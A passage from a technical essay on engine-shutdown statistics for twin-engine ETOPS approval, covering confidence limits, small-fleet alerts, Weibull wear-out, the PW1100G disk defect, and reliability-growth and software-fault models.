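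Nuclear analysts call the effect that raises the average risk of a double shutdown the state-of-knowledge correlation. Two pumps of the same design may fail independently, but they share an unknown failure rate, so if one is worse than expected, the other is too. An analyst who treats the two rates as separately uncertain will underestimate that risk. The error is only 18% for an engine with five shutdowns, but for a component whose failure rate could plausibly be ten times the analyst's middle estimate, the average risk of a double failure can be seven times the square of the average rate.

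### Why the FAA uses the observed rate

The FAA justified its 2007 rule mostly by what happens after approval. The agency keeps monitoring the world fleet, and the manufacturer must issue instructions to airlines, as appropriate, to keep the rate within the limit. The manufacturer must also investigate any shutdown that its design caused and report the result, according to the rule text reproduced by ARSA (2024), a trade association for aircraft repair stations. For a twin approved before it entered service, the manufacturer must track and resolve problems for at least the first 250,000 engine hours. After that, the tracking continues until the rate is within the limit and the FAA judges it stable, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile.

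Monitoring corrects many of the test's mistakes. If an engine with a true rate of 0.04 passes by luck and its fleet flies another 250,000 hours over the following year, its observed rate for that year has a 93% chance of exceeding 0.02. Even if the whole fleet spent that year on ten-hour flights up to three hours from an airport, the chance of an independent double shutdown would be only about one in 1,200. Such an engine would have roughly 12,000 single shutdowns for every double one, so regulators would almost certainly notice the problem before it killed anyone.

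This is the strongest argument for using the observed rate, but it applies only when a common, survivable event gives warning of a rare, fatal one. It is much weaker when a single cause can stop both engines. If one shutdown in 1,000 has such a cause, there are only about 1,000 single shutdowns for every double one, and all of those single shutdowns may have other causes.

The FAA also relies on corrective action. The proposed rule required the manufacturer to correct every cause of a shutdown. Boeing and General Electric objected that some causes are never found and some have no available remedy. The FAA accepted this but rejected wording that would have let manufacturers stop once they predicted that the rate would just meet the limit. It wanted them to correct as many causes as possible, to offset problems that nobody had foreseen. This gives some of the protection of a confidence limit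 by requiring engineering work instead of more hours in service.

The requirement does not apply to engines with a shutdown rate at or below 0.02, or 0.01 for diversions longer than 180 minutes. So if an engine passes by luck, the causes of the shutdowns it did have do not need to be corrected. The FAA can still order a correction if it considers a particular cause unsafe, whatever the rate.

Experience with earlier engines also supports the FAA's approach. Before 1985 the agency thought 0.02 was the best rate the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. An engine with a true rate of 0.01 has a 96% chance of passing the 180-minute test. If most new engines are that good, requiring a confidence limit would mainly delay the approval of good engines.

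Requiring a confidence limit could delay approval considerably. A fleet with 250,000 hours could have only one shutdown if it had to show at 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.02. An engine with a true rate of 0.01 would fail that test 71% of the time. For diversions longer than 180 minutes, even no shutdowns in 250,000 hours would not be enough, because the upper limit would be 0.012. An engine with an observed rate of 0.01 would need 600,000 hours to meet the 0.02 limit at 95% confidence. A fleet of 100 twins flying ten hours a day would take ten months to accumulate those hours, and a fleet of ten would take eight years.

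### When a fleet has flown few hours

The case for a confidence limit gets stronger as the hours decrease. The FAA may accept fewer than 250,000 hours, for example if the same engine has a record on another aircraft. If the FAA accepted 50,000 and still looked only at the observed rate, it would allow one shutdown, and an engine with a true rate of 0.04 would have a 41% chance of passing. An engine with no shutdowns would pass after any number of hours, because its observed rate would be zero.

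The minimum number of hours therefore gives much of the protection that a confidence limit would. Without the minimum, a manufacturer with a poor engine would have a reason to apply early, before the shutdowns accumulated. An upper confidence limit on the shutdown rate gives the manufacturer a reason to wait instead, because the limit is higher when there is little data. It also seems fair to put the burden of proof on the manufacturer and the airlines, since they gain from the approval, while the passengers bear the risk and cannot judge it.

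The FAA could get much of this protection without requiring every engine to show a rate of 0.02 or lower at 95% confidence. For 180-minute approval, it could keep the present limit on the observed rate and also require the 95% upper limit to be no higher than 0.05. An engine with five shutdowns in 250,000 hours would still pass. With 100,000 hours, an engine would be allowed one shutdown instead of two, and with 50,000 it could not pass on its service record alone. The manufacturer would then have to add tests or evidence from related engines, and the regulator could see how much of the case depended on them.

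The 2007 rule also lets the FAA approve an engine that exceeds the limits. The FAA's earlier guidance had described the limits as approximate. The final rule made them firm but added "unless otherwise approved by the FAA", because a good engine in a small fleet might be slightly over the limit by chance. That is a sensible reason for an exception, but a poor engine in a small fleet can also be slightly under the limit by chance, and the rule has no matching provision for that case.

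### Airlines with few aircraft

The problem is worse for individual airlines, which have far fewer hours than the world fleet. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Continuous airworthiness maintenance program (CAMP) for two-engine ETOPS* (2008) sets alert levels for an airline's own 12-month rate. They are 0.05 per 1,000 engine hours for diversions of up to 120 minutes, 0.03 for up to 180 minutes and 0.02 for most longer ones. An airline that exceeds its level has 30 days to review its operation for common causes and report to the FAA.

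The last two levels are higher than the corresponding limits for the world fleet. The FAA says the review is for airlines whose ordinary reliability programme has failed to keep the rate down, but a single shutdown can trigger it at a small airline. A twin flying ten hours a day accumulates 7,300 engine hours a year, so one shutdown in a year exceeds the 0.03 level for an airline with four or fewer such aircraft, and the 0.02 level for an airline with six or fewer.

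If an airline has four of these twins, approved for 180-minute diversions, and its engines have a true rate of 0.01, the airline has a 25% chance of exceeding the alert level in any year. If poor maintenance raised the true rate to 0.04, the chance would be 69%. An alert is therefore weak evidence that something is wrong, because it is only about 2.7 times as likely at the higher rate. An airline with 100 such aircraft would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of an alert at a true rate of 0.01, and a 93% chance at 0.04.

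Confidence limits would not solve this. With four aircraft and no shutdowns all year, the 95% upper limit is 0.10, which is above the alert threshold of 0.03, so an alert based on it would always be on. An alert based on the lower limit would come too late, because the airline would need four shutdowns in a year before the lower limit exceeded 0.03. By then its observed rate would be 0.14, seven times the world-fleet limit for 180-minute diversions.

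Airlines and manufacturers feared that the FAA would withdraw an approval because of one or two shutdowns the airline could not have prevented. The FAA replied that it will not do so solely because of a high rate, and acknowledged that an airline can exceed the level through "statistical chance". It will consider further action if more shutdowns suggest that the airline's corrections are not working, and will take into account that a small fleet may need a year to bring its average down.

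EASA likewise reviews small fleets case by case, and says that a single shutdown may cause a high rate early in service. It also warns that one event may require corrective action even when the overall rate is within the target. For an airline with four aircraft, finding out why an engine stopped is more useful than calculating the rate.

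## What if the failure rate changes with age?

A fleet's shutdown rate weights every engine hour equally, whether the engine is new or has flown for ten years. That works if the failure rate is constant, but many parts fail more often when they are new or old. After a year in service, a fleet has plenty of hours from young engines and none from old ones, so its shutdown rate can stay low until the engines start to wear out.

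### Infant mortality, wear-out and the Weibull distribution

"Infant mortality" is the engineering term for a failure rate that starts high and then falls. A few units leave the factory with a bad weld or a loose connector and soon fail, and those that remain are sounder on average. (A rate can also fall because the manufacturer fixes faults, but that helps old units as well as new ones.) Wear-out is a rate that rises with age, for example because metal fatigues. Between the two, the rate may be roughly constant because the remaining causes of failure, such as bird strikes on an engine, don't depend on age. A graph of the failure rate across all three stages is shaped like a bathtub.

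The Weibull distribution can describe any one of the stages. The chance that a unit survives to age t is

S(t) = e^(−(t/η)^m)

and its failure rate at that age is

λ(t) = (m/η) × (t/η)^(m−1)

Here η is the characteristic life, the age by which 63% of units have failed, and m is the shape parameter. (Textbooks usually write the shape as β, which is also the symbol for the common-cause fraction.) The failure rate falls with age if m is below 1 and rises if m is above 1. If m is exactly 1, the rate is constant and η is the mean life. If m is 3, doubling a unit's age multiplies its failure rate by four.

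The shape determines whether scheduled replacement helps. A part with a shape of 3 and a characteristic life of 10,000 hours has a 63% chance of failing within 10,000 hours if it isn't replaced. Replacing it every 1,000 hours cuts the chance of any failure in that time to 1%. For a part with a shape of 0.5 and a characteristic life of 100,000 hours, the same schedule raises the chance from 27% to 63%, because each new part brings back infant mortality.

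### Six patterns in airline components

Airlines once assumed that nearly everything wore out, so more frequent overhauls would mean fewer failures. Nowlan and Heap (1978), in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, examined how the failure rates of United Airlines components changed with age, and found six patterns:

| Pattern | How the failure rate changes with age | Share of components |
|---|---|---|
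| A | High, then constant, then rising (bathtub) | 4% |
| B | Roughly constant, then rising sharply | 2% |
| C | Rising gradually throughout | 5% |
| D | Low when new, rising quickly to a constant rate | 7% |
| E | Constant | 14% |
| F | High when new, then roughly constant | 68% |

According to ReliaMag's *The Six Failure Patterns*, the bathtub curve fitted only 4% of components, and 89% had no wear-out stage. Accendo Reliability's *How To Manage Each Failure Pattern With An Effective Maintenance Strategy* gives the same percentages as shares of failures, but they are shares of component types, so a type that failed often counted no more than one that failed rarely.

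Nowlan and Heap concluded that replacing equipment at some maximum age, and doing nothing else, would have little or no effect on the failure rate (quoted in WBDG, a guide for building engineers). The US Navy's submarine maintenance planners later studied their own equipment and also found random failure more common than wear-out (Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data*).

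An assessor still has to consider wear-out in an engine, because the components that do wear out include highly stressed metal parts, whose failure can be the most dangerous. Maintenance can also keep wear-out from appearing in the statistics. If mechanics always replace a part at 5,000 hours, nobody learns how often it would fail at 8,000.

### Why total hours mislead

Suppose that 100 engines have each run 1,000 hours without failure. If their lives follow a Weibull distribution, the chance of this is

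S(1,000)^100 = e^(−100 × (1,000/η)^m)

Setting the chance to 5% gives the 95% lower limit on the characteristic life:

η = 1,000 × (100/3.0)^(1/m)

With a constant failure rate, the mean life is at least about 33,000 hours, and at that limit 14% of engines would fail by 5,000 hours. With a Weibull shape of 3, the same record shows only that the characteristic life is above about 3,200 hours, and at that limit 98% of engines would fail by 5,000 hours.

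How the hours are spread over the engines makes no difference if the rate is constant, but a great deal if it rises. Here are three ways to accumulate 100,000 hours without failure:

| Engines | Hours each | Lower limit on characteristic life, constant rate | Lower limit, shape of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 33,000 hours | 690 hours |
| 100 | 1,000 | 33,000 hours | 3,200 hours |
| 10 | 10,000 | 33,000 hours | 15,000 hours |

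Showing a characteristic life of 33,000 hours with a shape of 3 would require running each of the 100 engines for about 10,400 hours, or about 111,000 engines for 1,000 hours each.

A record without failures also provides no evidence about the shape, so the assessor has to assume one, usually based on how similar parts have failed. The higher the assumed shape, the closer the lower limit is to 1,000 hours. If the assessor cannot rule out a sudden onset of wear-out, the record provides no evidence about ages that no engine has reached.

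The ages at which failures happened help show whether the failure rate changes with age. Suppose 28 engines have each run 3,650 hours, about 100,000 in total, with two shutdowns. If both happened after 3,000 hours, the assessor should suspect wear-out, because the chance of that under a constant rate is only 3%. The overall shutdown rate can't reveal this pattern, because it would be the same if both shutdowns had happened in the first week.

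### Fleet leaders and maturity

EASA expects a new engine type to need 100,000 fleet hours to reach stable reliability, and thinks an individual engine needs 3,000 to 4,000 hours before its problems appear. It therefore wants assessors to consider the fleet leaders, the units with the most use, as well as the fleet's total hours.

EASA also normally requires twelve months in service, which helps ensure that some engines get old enough. A fleet of 100 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day would reach 100,000 engine hours in 50 days, but each engine would have run only 500 hours. After a year at that pace, the first engines would have run 3,650 hours, within EASA's range.

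A fleet leader can provide as much evidence as many younger engines. If one of the 100 engines above had run 5,000 hours instead of 1,000, the fleet's total hours would be only 4% higher. But with a shape of 3, an engine's weight in the calculation is proportional to the cube of its age, so this one would count as much as 125 engines at 1,000 hours. The lower limit on the characteristic life would rise from 3,200 to 4,200 hours.

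That calculation assumes all the engines are alike. If one in 20 has a hidden flaw, a single fleet leader has a 95% chance of not having it, and even ten leaders have a 60% chance of all being sound.

EASA considers an engine family mature after 500,000 hours if it has flown in a wide range of conditions and each approved model has met its reliability target for at least two years. EASA's reliability board then stops meeting regularly, and the manufacturer reports its basic statistics yearly if nothing seems wrong. This makes sense for design faults that show up early, but it relaxes reporting before most engines are old. The manufacturer must still watch for trends, including those limited to one model or a range of serial numbers.

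### Mature rates in safety calculations

The FAA tells manufacturers to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure using each component's constant failure rate, after infant mortality and before wear-out. If a component's rate changes within the aircraft's life, manufacturers may use reliability analysis to set its replacement time. That time may become a mandatory life limit if wear could contribute to a catastrophic or hazardous failure.

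A life limit can be very effective. With a shape parameter of 3, retiring a part at a tenth of its characteristic life keeps the chance of failure to 1 in 1,000. But setting that limit requires knowing the characteristic life, and a year of service with no failures will not establish it.

The mature failure rate does not apply to early service. Suppose a component fails at five times its mature rate for its first 500 hours, in an aircraft that will fly 60,000 hours. Over the aircraft's life, this raises the component's average failure rate by only 3%. But if the aircraft depends on two such components, both new, then for their first 500 hours the chance of both failing in the same hour is 25 times the value calculated from the mature rate. When an aircraft type has just entered service, every aircraft in the fleet is in this period.

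The regulators deal with this by asking for caution rather than setting a separate target. Where a new system lacks data, the FAA asks for extra conservatism in the analysis or design, which the manufacturer can relax as it gains service experience, for example by extending the time between checks. For systems that matter on long flights, EASA suggests temporary restrictions or extra inspections if a new component's uncertain failure rate could push the result past the target. These precautions seem sensible, but their strength depends on the assessor's guess about how high the early failure rate might be.

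Ageing also weakens the assumption that paired parts fail independently. If both engines on a twin-engine aircraft age together from new to retirement with a shape parameter of 3, the average risk of a double failure is 1.8 times what the fleet's average rate implies, because both engines reach their highest failure rates at the same time. Pairing the oldest engines with the newest would reduce that ratio to 0.3. The FAA asks manufacturers to consider the wear of similar, similarly loaded parts when they plan maintenance.

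### The PW1100G powder-metal defect

Pratt & Whitney's PW1100G engine powers many aircraft of the Airbus A320neo family. Some of its most heavily loaded rotating parts, including the disks that hold the turbine blades, are made from metal powder. Contaminated powder can leave a flaw inside the finished part, and a crack can grow from that flaw over repeated flights. If the part breaks, the pieces can fly out of the engine and destroy the aircraft.

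The first warning came in March 2020, when a turbine disk broke in a V2500, an older engine that uses similar material, and debris went through its cowling. Pratt & Whitney blamed a flaw beneath the surface that inspectors had missed, and identified 55 PW1100Gs worldwide that needed replacement disks, according to American Machinist. In the United States, the company's analysis at first found fewer than ten affected engines of the two types, but the FAA later proposed inspecting as many as 189 (Aviation Week's *Material Defect Prompts PW1100G-JM Inspection Mandate*).

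In December 2022, a compressor rotor failed on an A320neo, the engine shut down and the crew abandoned the take-off. AirInsight's *Material anomaly requires more Geared Turbofan inspections* links this incident to the next round of inspections. By August 2023, Pratt & Whitney had identified 201 engines with suspect turbine disks, and the problem could affect more than 900 aircraft, according to AirlinerWatch's *EU and US Extend Deadlines for Inspection of Pratt and Whitney PW1100G* (2023).

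The FAA (2024) then issued a broader directive covering 430 engines on US aircraft. It applied to parts made from powder produced between November 2015 and September 2021, which the FAA warned could fail significantly earlier than previously determined. Airlines had to inspect turbine disks with ultrasound by 3,800 flights, or 2,800 for the higher-thrust engines, and retire most affected parts by 7,000 or 5,000 flights, respectively. Parts already past their limits were allowed another 100 flights, which the FAA treated as about a month of operation.

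At that pace, an engine takes 28 months to reach 2,800 flights. If each flight lasts two hours, it will have run 5,600 hours, well beyond the 3,000 to 4,000 that EASA thinks it takes for an engine's problems to appear. Hours are also the wrong unit for this kind of damage, because the stress comes mainly from starting, accelerating and stopping. An engine that makes one ten-hour flight a day would need nearly eight years to reach 2,800 flights.

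The shutdown rate would have given almost no warning either. If 900 twin-engine aircraft had each made 2,400 two-hour flights, their engines would have run for 8.6 million hours. One broken rotor would add 0.0001 shutdowns per 1,000 hours to the rate, less than 1% of the limit for 180-minute diversions. The December 2022 failure probably would not count, because EASA's definition only includes shutdowns from decision speed onward, and crews normally abandon a take-off before reaching that speed.

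Inspection is much more informative because it can find cracks before anything breaks. The FAA's directive does not give the proportion of inspected parts that had cracks. It requires airlines to replace a part after any crack "indication". The FAA adopted that wording after Lufthansa Technik, a maintenance company, pointed out that the test cannot distinguish a crack from another anomaly. The parent company, Raytheon Technologies (2023), now called RTX, said on its third-quarter 2023 earnings call that its outlook was unchanged after the early removals and inspections. If 201 inspections had found no cracks, the 95% upper limit on the proportion of similar parts with detectable cracks would be 1.5%. That would still be a lot of disks in a large fleet, and a sound disk can crack later, so airlines have to repeat the inspections.

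Because the defect took years to appear, Pratt & Whitney had used nearly six years' worth of suspect powder. In September 2023 it planned to remove 600–700 engines on top of about 500 already due for overhaul (Aviation Week's *Revamped PW1100G Inspection Timing Could Ground 650 A320neos In Early 2024*). RTX expected each engine to be out of use for 250–300 days and an average of 350 aircraft to be grounded from 2024 to 2026 (Aviation Week's *RTX Removal Program To Address GTF Problems*). Airlines were still returning grounded jets to service in August 2026 (BNN Bloomberg's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger*, 2026). The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Engines* (2026) extended the inspections to some of Pratt & Whitney's older engines.

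### How a rolling average lags

A regulator who keeps monitoring a fleet should eventually notice wear-out, if enough engines are affected. But EASA follows the average shutdown rate over the past 12 months, updated each quarter, and an average of this kind lags behind a rising rate. Suppose a fleet flies the same number of hours each quarter, and its shutdown rate has been steady at 0.010 per 1,000 hours for a year before it starts to climb:

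| Quarter | Rate in that quarter | Average over the past 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.011 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.030 | 0.023 |

The rate passes 0.02 in the third quarter, but the average does not pass 0.02 until the fourth, when the rate has reached 0.03. The risk of two independent shutdowns depends on the square of the rate, so by then it is 1.8 times the risk calculated from the average.

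A shorter period would reduce the lag but cause more false alarms. If a fleet flies 250,000 hours a quarter and its true rate stays at 0.01, the quarterly rate has a 4% chance of exceeding 0.02 by luck, compared with 0.2% for the 12-month rate.

A growing fleet can hide wear-out for longer because new engines keep the average failure rate down. Suppose 20 old engines have a rate of 0.05, 180 new ones have a rate of 0.005, and all fly the same hours. The average is 0.0095, which is low enough for the longest diversions. But for an aircraft with two old engines, the risk of a double shutdown is 28 times the risk calculated from the average.

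Grouping engines by age would reveal the problem much sooner. At ten hours a day each, the 20 old engines would accumulate 73,000 hours in a year and have a 71% chance of at least three shutdowns. If they were as reliable as the new ones, the chance would be 0.6%.

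## How much can be claimed when faults are found and fixed?

A failure rate can also fall as a fleet builds up hours, because engineers investigate failures and change the design. They call this reliability growth. The record then includes failures from faults that have since been fixed, so a simple average overstates the current rate. The hard part is judging how much the fixes have lowered the rate.

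### The Duane and Crow-AMSAA models

In 1964 J. T. Duane of General Electric described how the failure rates of five types of equipment changed during testing. According to *Reliability Growth Models*, the equipment included hydro-mechanical devices, aircraft generators and a jet engine, and engineers modified it promptly after failures. Duane plotted the cumulative failure rate (failures so far divided by test hours so far) against the test hours, with logarithmic scales on both axes. The points usually fell close to a straight line sloping downwards.

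In the 1970s Larry Crow, of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned the line into a Poisson model whose rate changes with time. The expected number of failures by time t is

N(t) = a × t^b

and the current failure rate is the slope of that curve:

λ(t) = a × b × t^(b−1)

These a and b are not the parameters of the gamma prior. The failure rate is constant if b is 1 and falls if b is below 1. The current rate divided by the cumulative rate, a × t^(b−1), equals b. *The abcd Reliability Growth Model*, a NASA paper by Harry Jones, gives 0.4 to 0.8 as the typical range for b.

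To estimate b from n failures at times s₁, s₂, … , sₙ in a test of length T, the assessor calculates

b = n / [ln(T/s₁) + ln(T/s₂) + … + ln(T/sₙ)]

and then a = n/T^b. Early failures have large logarithms, so a record with most of its failures near the start gives a low b.

Suppose a new engine type has ten shutdowns in its first 100,000 hours, after 160, 2,000, 6,000, 12,000, 20,000, 30,000, 42,000, 56,000, 72,000 and 90,000 hours. The logarithms add up to 20, so b is 0.5. The cumulative rate is 0.1 per 1,000 hours, and the current rate is half that, 0.05 per 1,000 hours or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The current rate just meets the FAA's limit for 120-minute diversions, but the cumulative rate is twice the limit.

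If the line is extended with b at 0.5, the failure rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the hours. Lowering it from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per hour, a factor of 50,000, would take 2.5 billion times as many hours, or 2.5 × 10¹⁴, and engineers would have to deal with about 500,000 failures in that time.

Even that figure is very uncertain. If the first shutdown had come after 1,600 hours instead of 160, b would be 0.57 and reaching 10⁻⁹ would take 35 times as long. The 95% confidence interval for b runs from 0.24 to 0.85. That excludes a constant rate, so the engine has almost certainly improved, but ten failures are too few to show with any precision how fast. Even at the favourable end of the interval, reaching 10⁻⁹ would take 58 billion hours.

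Reliability growth also tends to stop. Harry Jones compared the initial and final failure rates in 14 sets of test data from two US military handbooks, and the final rate averaged 14% of the initial one. The initial rates are uncertain, since the one for the largest set comes from a single failure after 0.7 hours. Crow used that set to illustrate his model. Duane's graphical method gives a b of 0.72 for its 56 failures, and Crow's formula gives 0.93. The handbook calls the growth small but statistically significant, which Jones considers a serious misinterpretation. He seems to be right, because a constant rate would give a b of 0.93 or lower more than a quarter of the time. Jones's own curve for these data is roughly one early failure followed by a constant rate.

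The US National Research Council points out in *Reliability Growth* (2015) that the model's failure rate falls smoothly during a test, even while nobody is changing the design, whereas real improvements come in steps when engineers install fixes. The model also assumes that only the design changes. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix what they find and then test it in the heat, its failure rate may rise although it has fewer faults. Moving to easier conditions may lower the failure rate even if nothing has been fixed. Changes in conditions also make it harder to interpret trends in how often human drivers have to take over from driverless cars.

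### Models for software

Software models try to describe the faults themselves. The Jelinski-Moranda model, from 1972, assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that engineers remove each one perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. Before the i-th failure, the program's failure rate is therefore

φ × (N − i + 1)

as Spreij (1985) writes it in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*. Every fix lowers the rate by the same amount. The Goel-Okumoto model also gives all faults the same rate and assumes perfect repair, but treats the initial number of faults as random, with an average of N. The expected number of failures by time t is N × (1 − e^(−φt)), and the failure rate falls exponentially.

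Littlewood drops the assumption of equal rates and gives each fault its own rate, drawn from a gamma distribution with parameters c and d. Faults with high rates tend to show up first, so a fault that has caused no failure by time t probably has a low rate, with an average of c/(d + t). The first few fixes therefore reduce the overall failure rate a lot, and later ones reduce it less. Littlewood still assumes that every fix works.

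The choice of model has little effect on the estimate of the present rate but a very large effect on predictions. Fitted to the ten failures above, the Goel-Okumoto model gives about 11 initial faults and a current rate of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about half of Crow's figure. It predicts that the rate will fall to 10⁻⁹ per hour after another 465,000 hours, while Crow's model predicts that this will take over 400 million times as long. Ten failures are too few to determine which model is right.

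Other evidence strongly suggests that faults do not all cause failures at the same rate. In the experiment described in *Software reliability*, researchers ran programs repeatedly on independently generated inputs to measure how often each fault caused a failure. The rates varied so widely that they considered many popular models invalid. In one of the programs that Butler and Finelli used for their extrapolation, the first improvement cut the chance of failure per input by 0.87 and the last by 0.0004.

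### Adams's study of IBM software

Edward Adams of IBM published the best-known field data in 1984, from faults that customers reported between 1975 and 1980. A third of the reports concerned faults that would each cause a failure less than once in 60,000 months of operation, or 5,000 years, according to Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*. IBM could see such faults because it had so many customers: a thousand machines running for five years would meet each one about once. The data are also unusual in including how much customers used the software. IBM had that information because it charged by machine use, as Derek Jones (2020) explains in *What do we know about software reliability?*

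Ladkin concludes that testing can find the faults behind at most two-thirds of a program's failures, since no practical test would reveal the rarest third of its faults. But those faults can cause far less than a third of the failures, because each appears so rarely. Thirty-four faults that each appear once in 5,000 years together cause 0.007 failures a year, while a single fault that appears every five years causes 0.2, or 29 times as many.

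For the same reason, one more fix may do little to reduce failures. Adams found that most of the benefit of installing fixes in advance came from fixing a few faults that caused frequent failures, and these turned up early in the software's life. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Suppose a fix removes a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average, but has a 1% chance of adding one that causes a failure every five years. It removes 0.0002 failures a year and adds 0.002 on average, so the user is better off without it. Adams advised the typical user of well-used software to leave most faults alone until they caused trouble.

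That advice suits an office computer, but not a system whose first failure could kill people. In such a system, a rare fault may be worth fixing if the engineers can check the fix thoroughly.

### A worst-case bound

If the sizes of the faults are unknown, an assessor can assume the worst about them. *A conservative theory for long-term reliability-growth prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) gives a limit that needs only the number of faults.

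A fault with failure rate λ has a chance of e^(−λt) of causing no failure in t hours. If engineers remove every fault at its first failure, the fault's expected contribution to the failure rate after t hours is

λ × e^(−λt)

Frequent faults contribute little because they have almost certainly gone, and rare ones contribute little because they seldom cause failures. The worst case is in between. The slope of this expression is (1 − λt) × e^(−λt), which is zero when λ = 1/t, so the largest possible contribution is 1/(e × t), where e is about 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore has an expected failure rate of at most

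N / (e × t)

N has to be the number of faults at the start, not the number left, because the calculation averages over faults that have already gone.

With ten initial faults, the bound after 100,000 hours is 0.037 failures per 1,000 hours. Reducing it to 10⁻⁹ failures per hour would take 3.7 billion hours, which is impractical but 68,000 times less than the Crow trend needed. The trend takes longer because it assumes an unlimited supply of faults.

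The bound applies to the average failure rate, so an individual program can exceed it. With one initial fault the bound is 0.37/t, but a fault with a rate of 3/t has a 5% chance of going undetected in the test. A 95% limit for that program would therefore be 3/t, which is eight times the bound and the same as the rule of three.

Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, extended the method to the chance of surviving a further period. Take one initial fault, a test of T hours and another T hours of use. If x is the chance that the fault stays hidden during the test, it is also the chance that it stays hidden during the same length of use. The program survives the second period if the fault has gone or stays hidden again:

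(1 − x) + x² ≥ 0.75

The lowest value comes when x is one half. With five initial faults, this worst case falls to 24%, which is below the even chance that Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior gave after a failure-free test. The method therefore gives a higher figure than the flat prior only for programs with very few faults.

The method then depends on knowing N. Ladkin reports that good practice leaves up to one fault per 1,000 lines of code and that the best published projects had about one per 25,000, so a program of 100,000 lines might have a hundred faults or four. Only some would be dangerous. Bishop and Bloomfield mention 3–10% for some safety-related systems, or three to ten of the hundred. But Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability* (2000), doubt that anyone can trust statistical estimates of how many faults remain. If testers find more than N faults,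 the estimate was wrong, but the method provides no standard way to revise it.

Imperfect repair is easier to include. If a fault causes d failures on average before engineers remove it, the bound becomes N × d/(e × t). This bound does not cover repairs that create new faults.

### Does a fix restart the count?

Suppose that engineers fixed the cause of each of the ten shutdowns straight away, the last after 90,000 hours. An assessor could count this record in three simple ways:

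| Treatment of the fixes | Failures counted | Hours counted | 95% upper limit per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give no credit | 10 | 100,000 | 0.17 |
| Drop every fixed failure | 0 | 100,000 | 0.03 |
| Restart after the last fix | 0 | 10,000 | 0.30 |

Restarting the count of hours after a fix gives a worse limit than giving the fix no credit. Restarting makes sense only if the fix could have made the product worse, because if it had no effect, the earlier hours are still good evidence.

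A change to software can do serious harm. Littlewood and Strigini regard reliability growth modelling as one of the most successful techniques, and say that it can give accurate estimates of moderate reliability. However, it follows the overall trend and will not reveal that the latest fix failed or added a fault. Britain's nuclear industry therefore treats any changed program as a new one and requires its reliability to be demonstrated from scratch. Growth modelling can also require tests several hundred times as long as the average time between failures that they are meant to demonstrate.

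Restarting the count seems right for a reactor protection system, where engineers can repeat thousands of simulated demands after each change. For an engine with a new oil seal, it would discard good evidence about the turbine, bearings and fuel pump. A reasonable compromise for hardware is to keep the old hours for parts the change cannot affect and restart the count for the rest.

Dropping every fixed failure is the most dangerous of the three. Suppose the engine has 1,000 possible causes of shutdown, each with a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Together they produce ten shutdowns in 100,000 hours on average, nearly always from ten different causes. Fixing all ten causes perfectly lowers the true rate by only 1%, to 0.099 per 1,000 hours, but an assessor who drops the ten failures would report an upper limit of 0.03. The National Research Council describes two formal schemes, used by some US missile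 programmes, for discounting fixed failures. In simulations, both strongly overestimated reliability, especially when the true improvement was modest.

More careful methods give partial credit. Analysts multiply the failure rate of each corrected cause by one minus a "fix effectiveness factor", which comes from experts or past programmes. With a factor of 0.7, ten fixed failures would count as three. But in the example even a factor of 1 would barely reduce the total risk, because nearly all of it comes from causes that have not appeared yet.

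Repeated failures offer a way to estimate that hidden risk. A cause with rate λ has a probability of e^(−λT) of not appearing in T hours, so its expected contribution to the rate from unseen causes is λ × e^(−λT). Its probability of appearing exactly once is T times that, or λT × e^(−λT). Adding these up over all causes gives the Good-Turing estimate: the rate from unseen causes is roughly the number of causes seen exactly once, divided by T. If ten shutdowns have ten different causes, the estimated rate from unseen causes is still about 0.1 per 1,000 hours, and the fixes have removed almost none of the risk. If eight share one cause and the other two each have their own, the estimate is 0.02, and fixing the common cause has removed most of the risk. The method works only if causes stay in place long enough to recur, as they often do in a large fleet while airlines wait for new parts.

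### Corrective actions under ETOPS

The FAA gives credit for engine fixes, as with the lists of corrective actions for 120-minute approval. For 180-minute approval, if the existing requirements do not bring the rate down to 0.02 per 1,000 hours, the manufacturer must add requirements that it has demonstrated would. Where the rules require a corrective action for a shutdown, it must be "shown to be effective in preventing future occurrences". The manufacturer lists the action in a document that sets the configuration and maintenance for ETOPS aircraft, so the approval does not cover an aircraft without the fix.

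The rules don't define "effective" statistically. Suppose a fleet has ten shutdowns in 250,000 hours, six of them from the same bearing. The overall rate is 0.04 per 1,000 hours, and without the bearing failures it would be 0.016. If a new bearing were no better than the old one, there would be a 5% chance of no bearing shutdowns in the next 125,000 hours, so going that long without one would be reasonable evidence that the fix had some effect. Showing that it prevents 90% of the failures would take 1.25 million hours without a bearing shutdown. A manufacturer can get an answer much sooner by reproducing the failure on a test stand and running the new bearing under the same conditions.

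The other four shutdowns should stay in the estimate even if the manufacturer fixes their causes too. If each had a different cause, they are the best available evidence of how often causes that have not yet appeared will stop an engine.

### The record of US defence programmes

The US Defense Department has relied on reliability growth more than most buyers. Its contractors often build a system, test it, fix what fails and test again until reliability approaches the requirement. Before testing starts, planners draw a curve of the improvement they expect. One typical plan had a requirement of 65 hours between failures and aimed for 81 in the initial operational test. Its target for development testing was 90, to allow for failures that would appear only with military users in realistic conditions.

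The National Research Council found that half of the 52 major systems evaluated by the department's test office between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, but all of them went into full-rate production anyway. The share of operational tests of major systems that met the reliability requirement fell from 41% in 1985–1990 to 20% in 1996–2000. Frank Kendall, a senior procurement official, told the Council's panel that the problem became very serious in the mid-1990s, when reforms abolished military standards and cut engineering staff.

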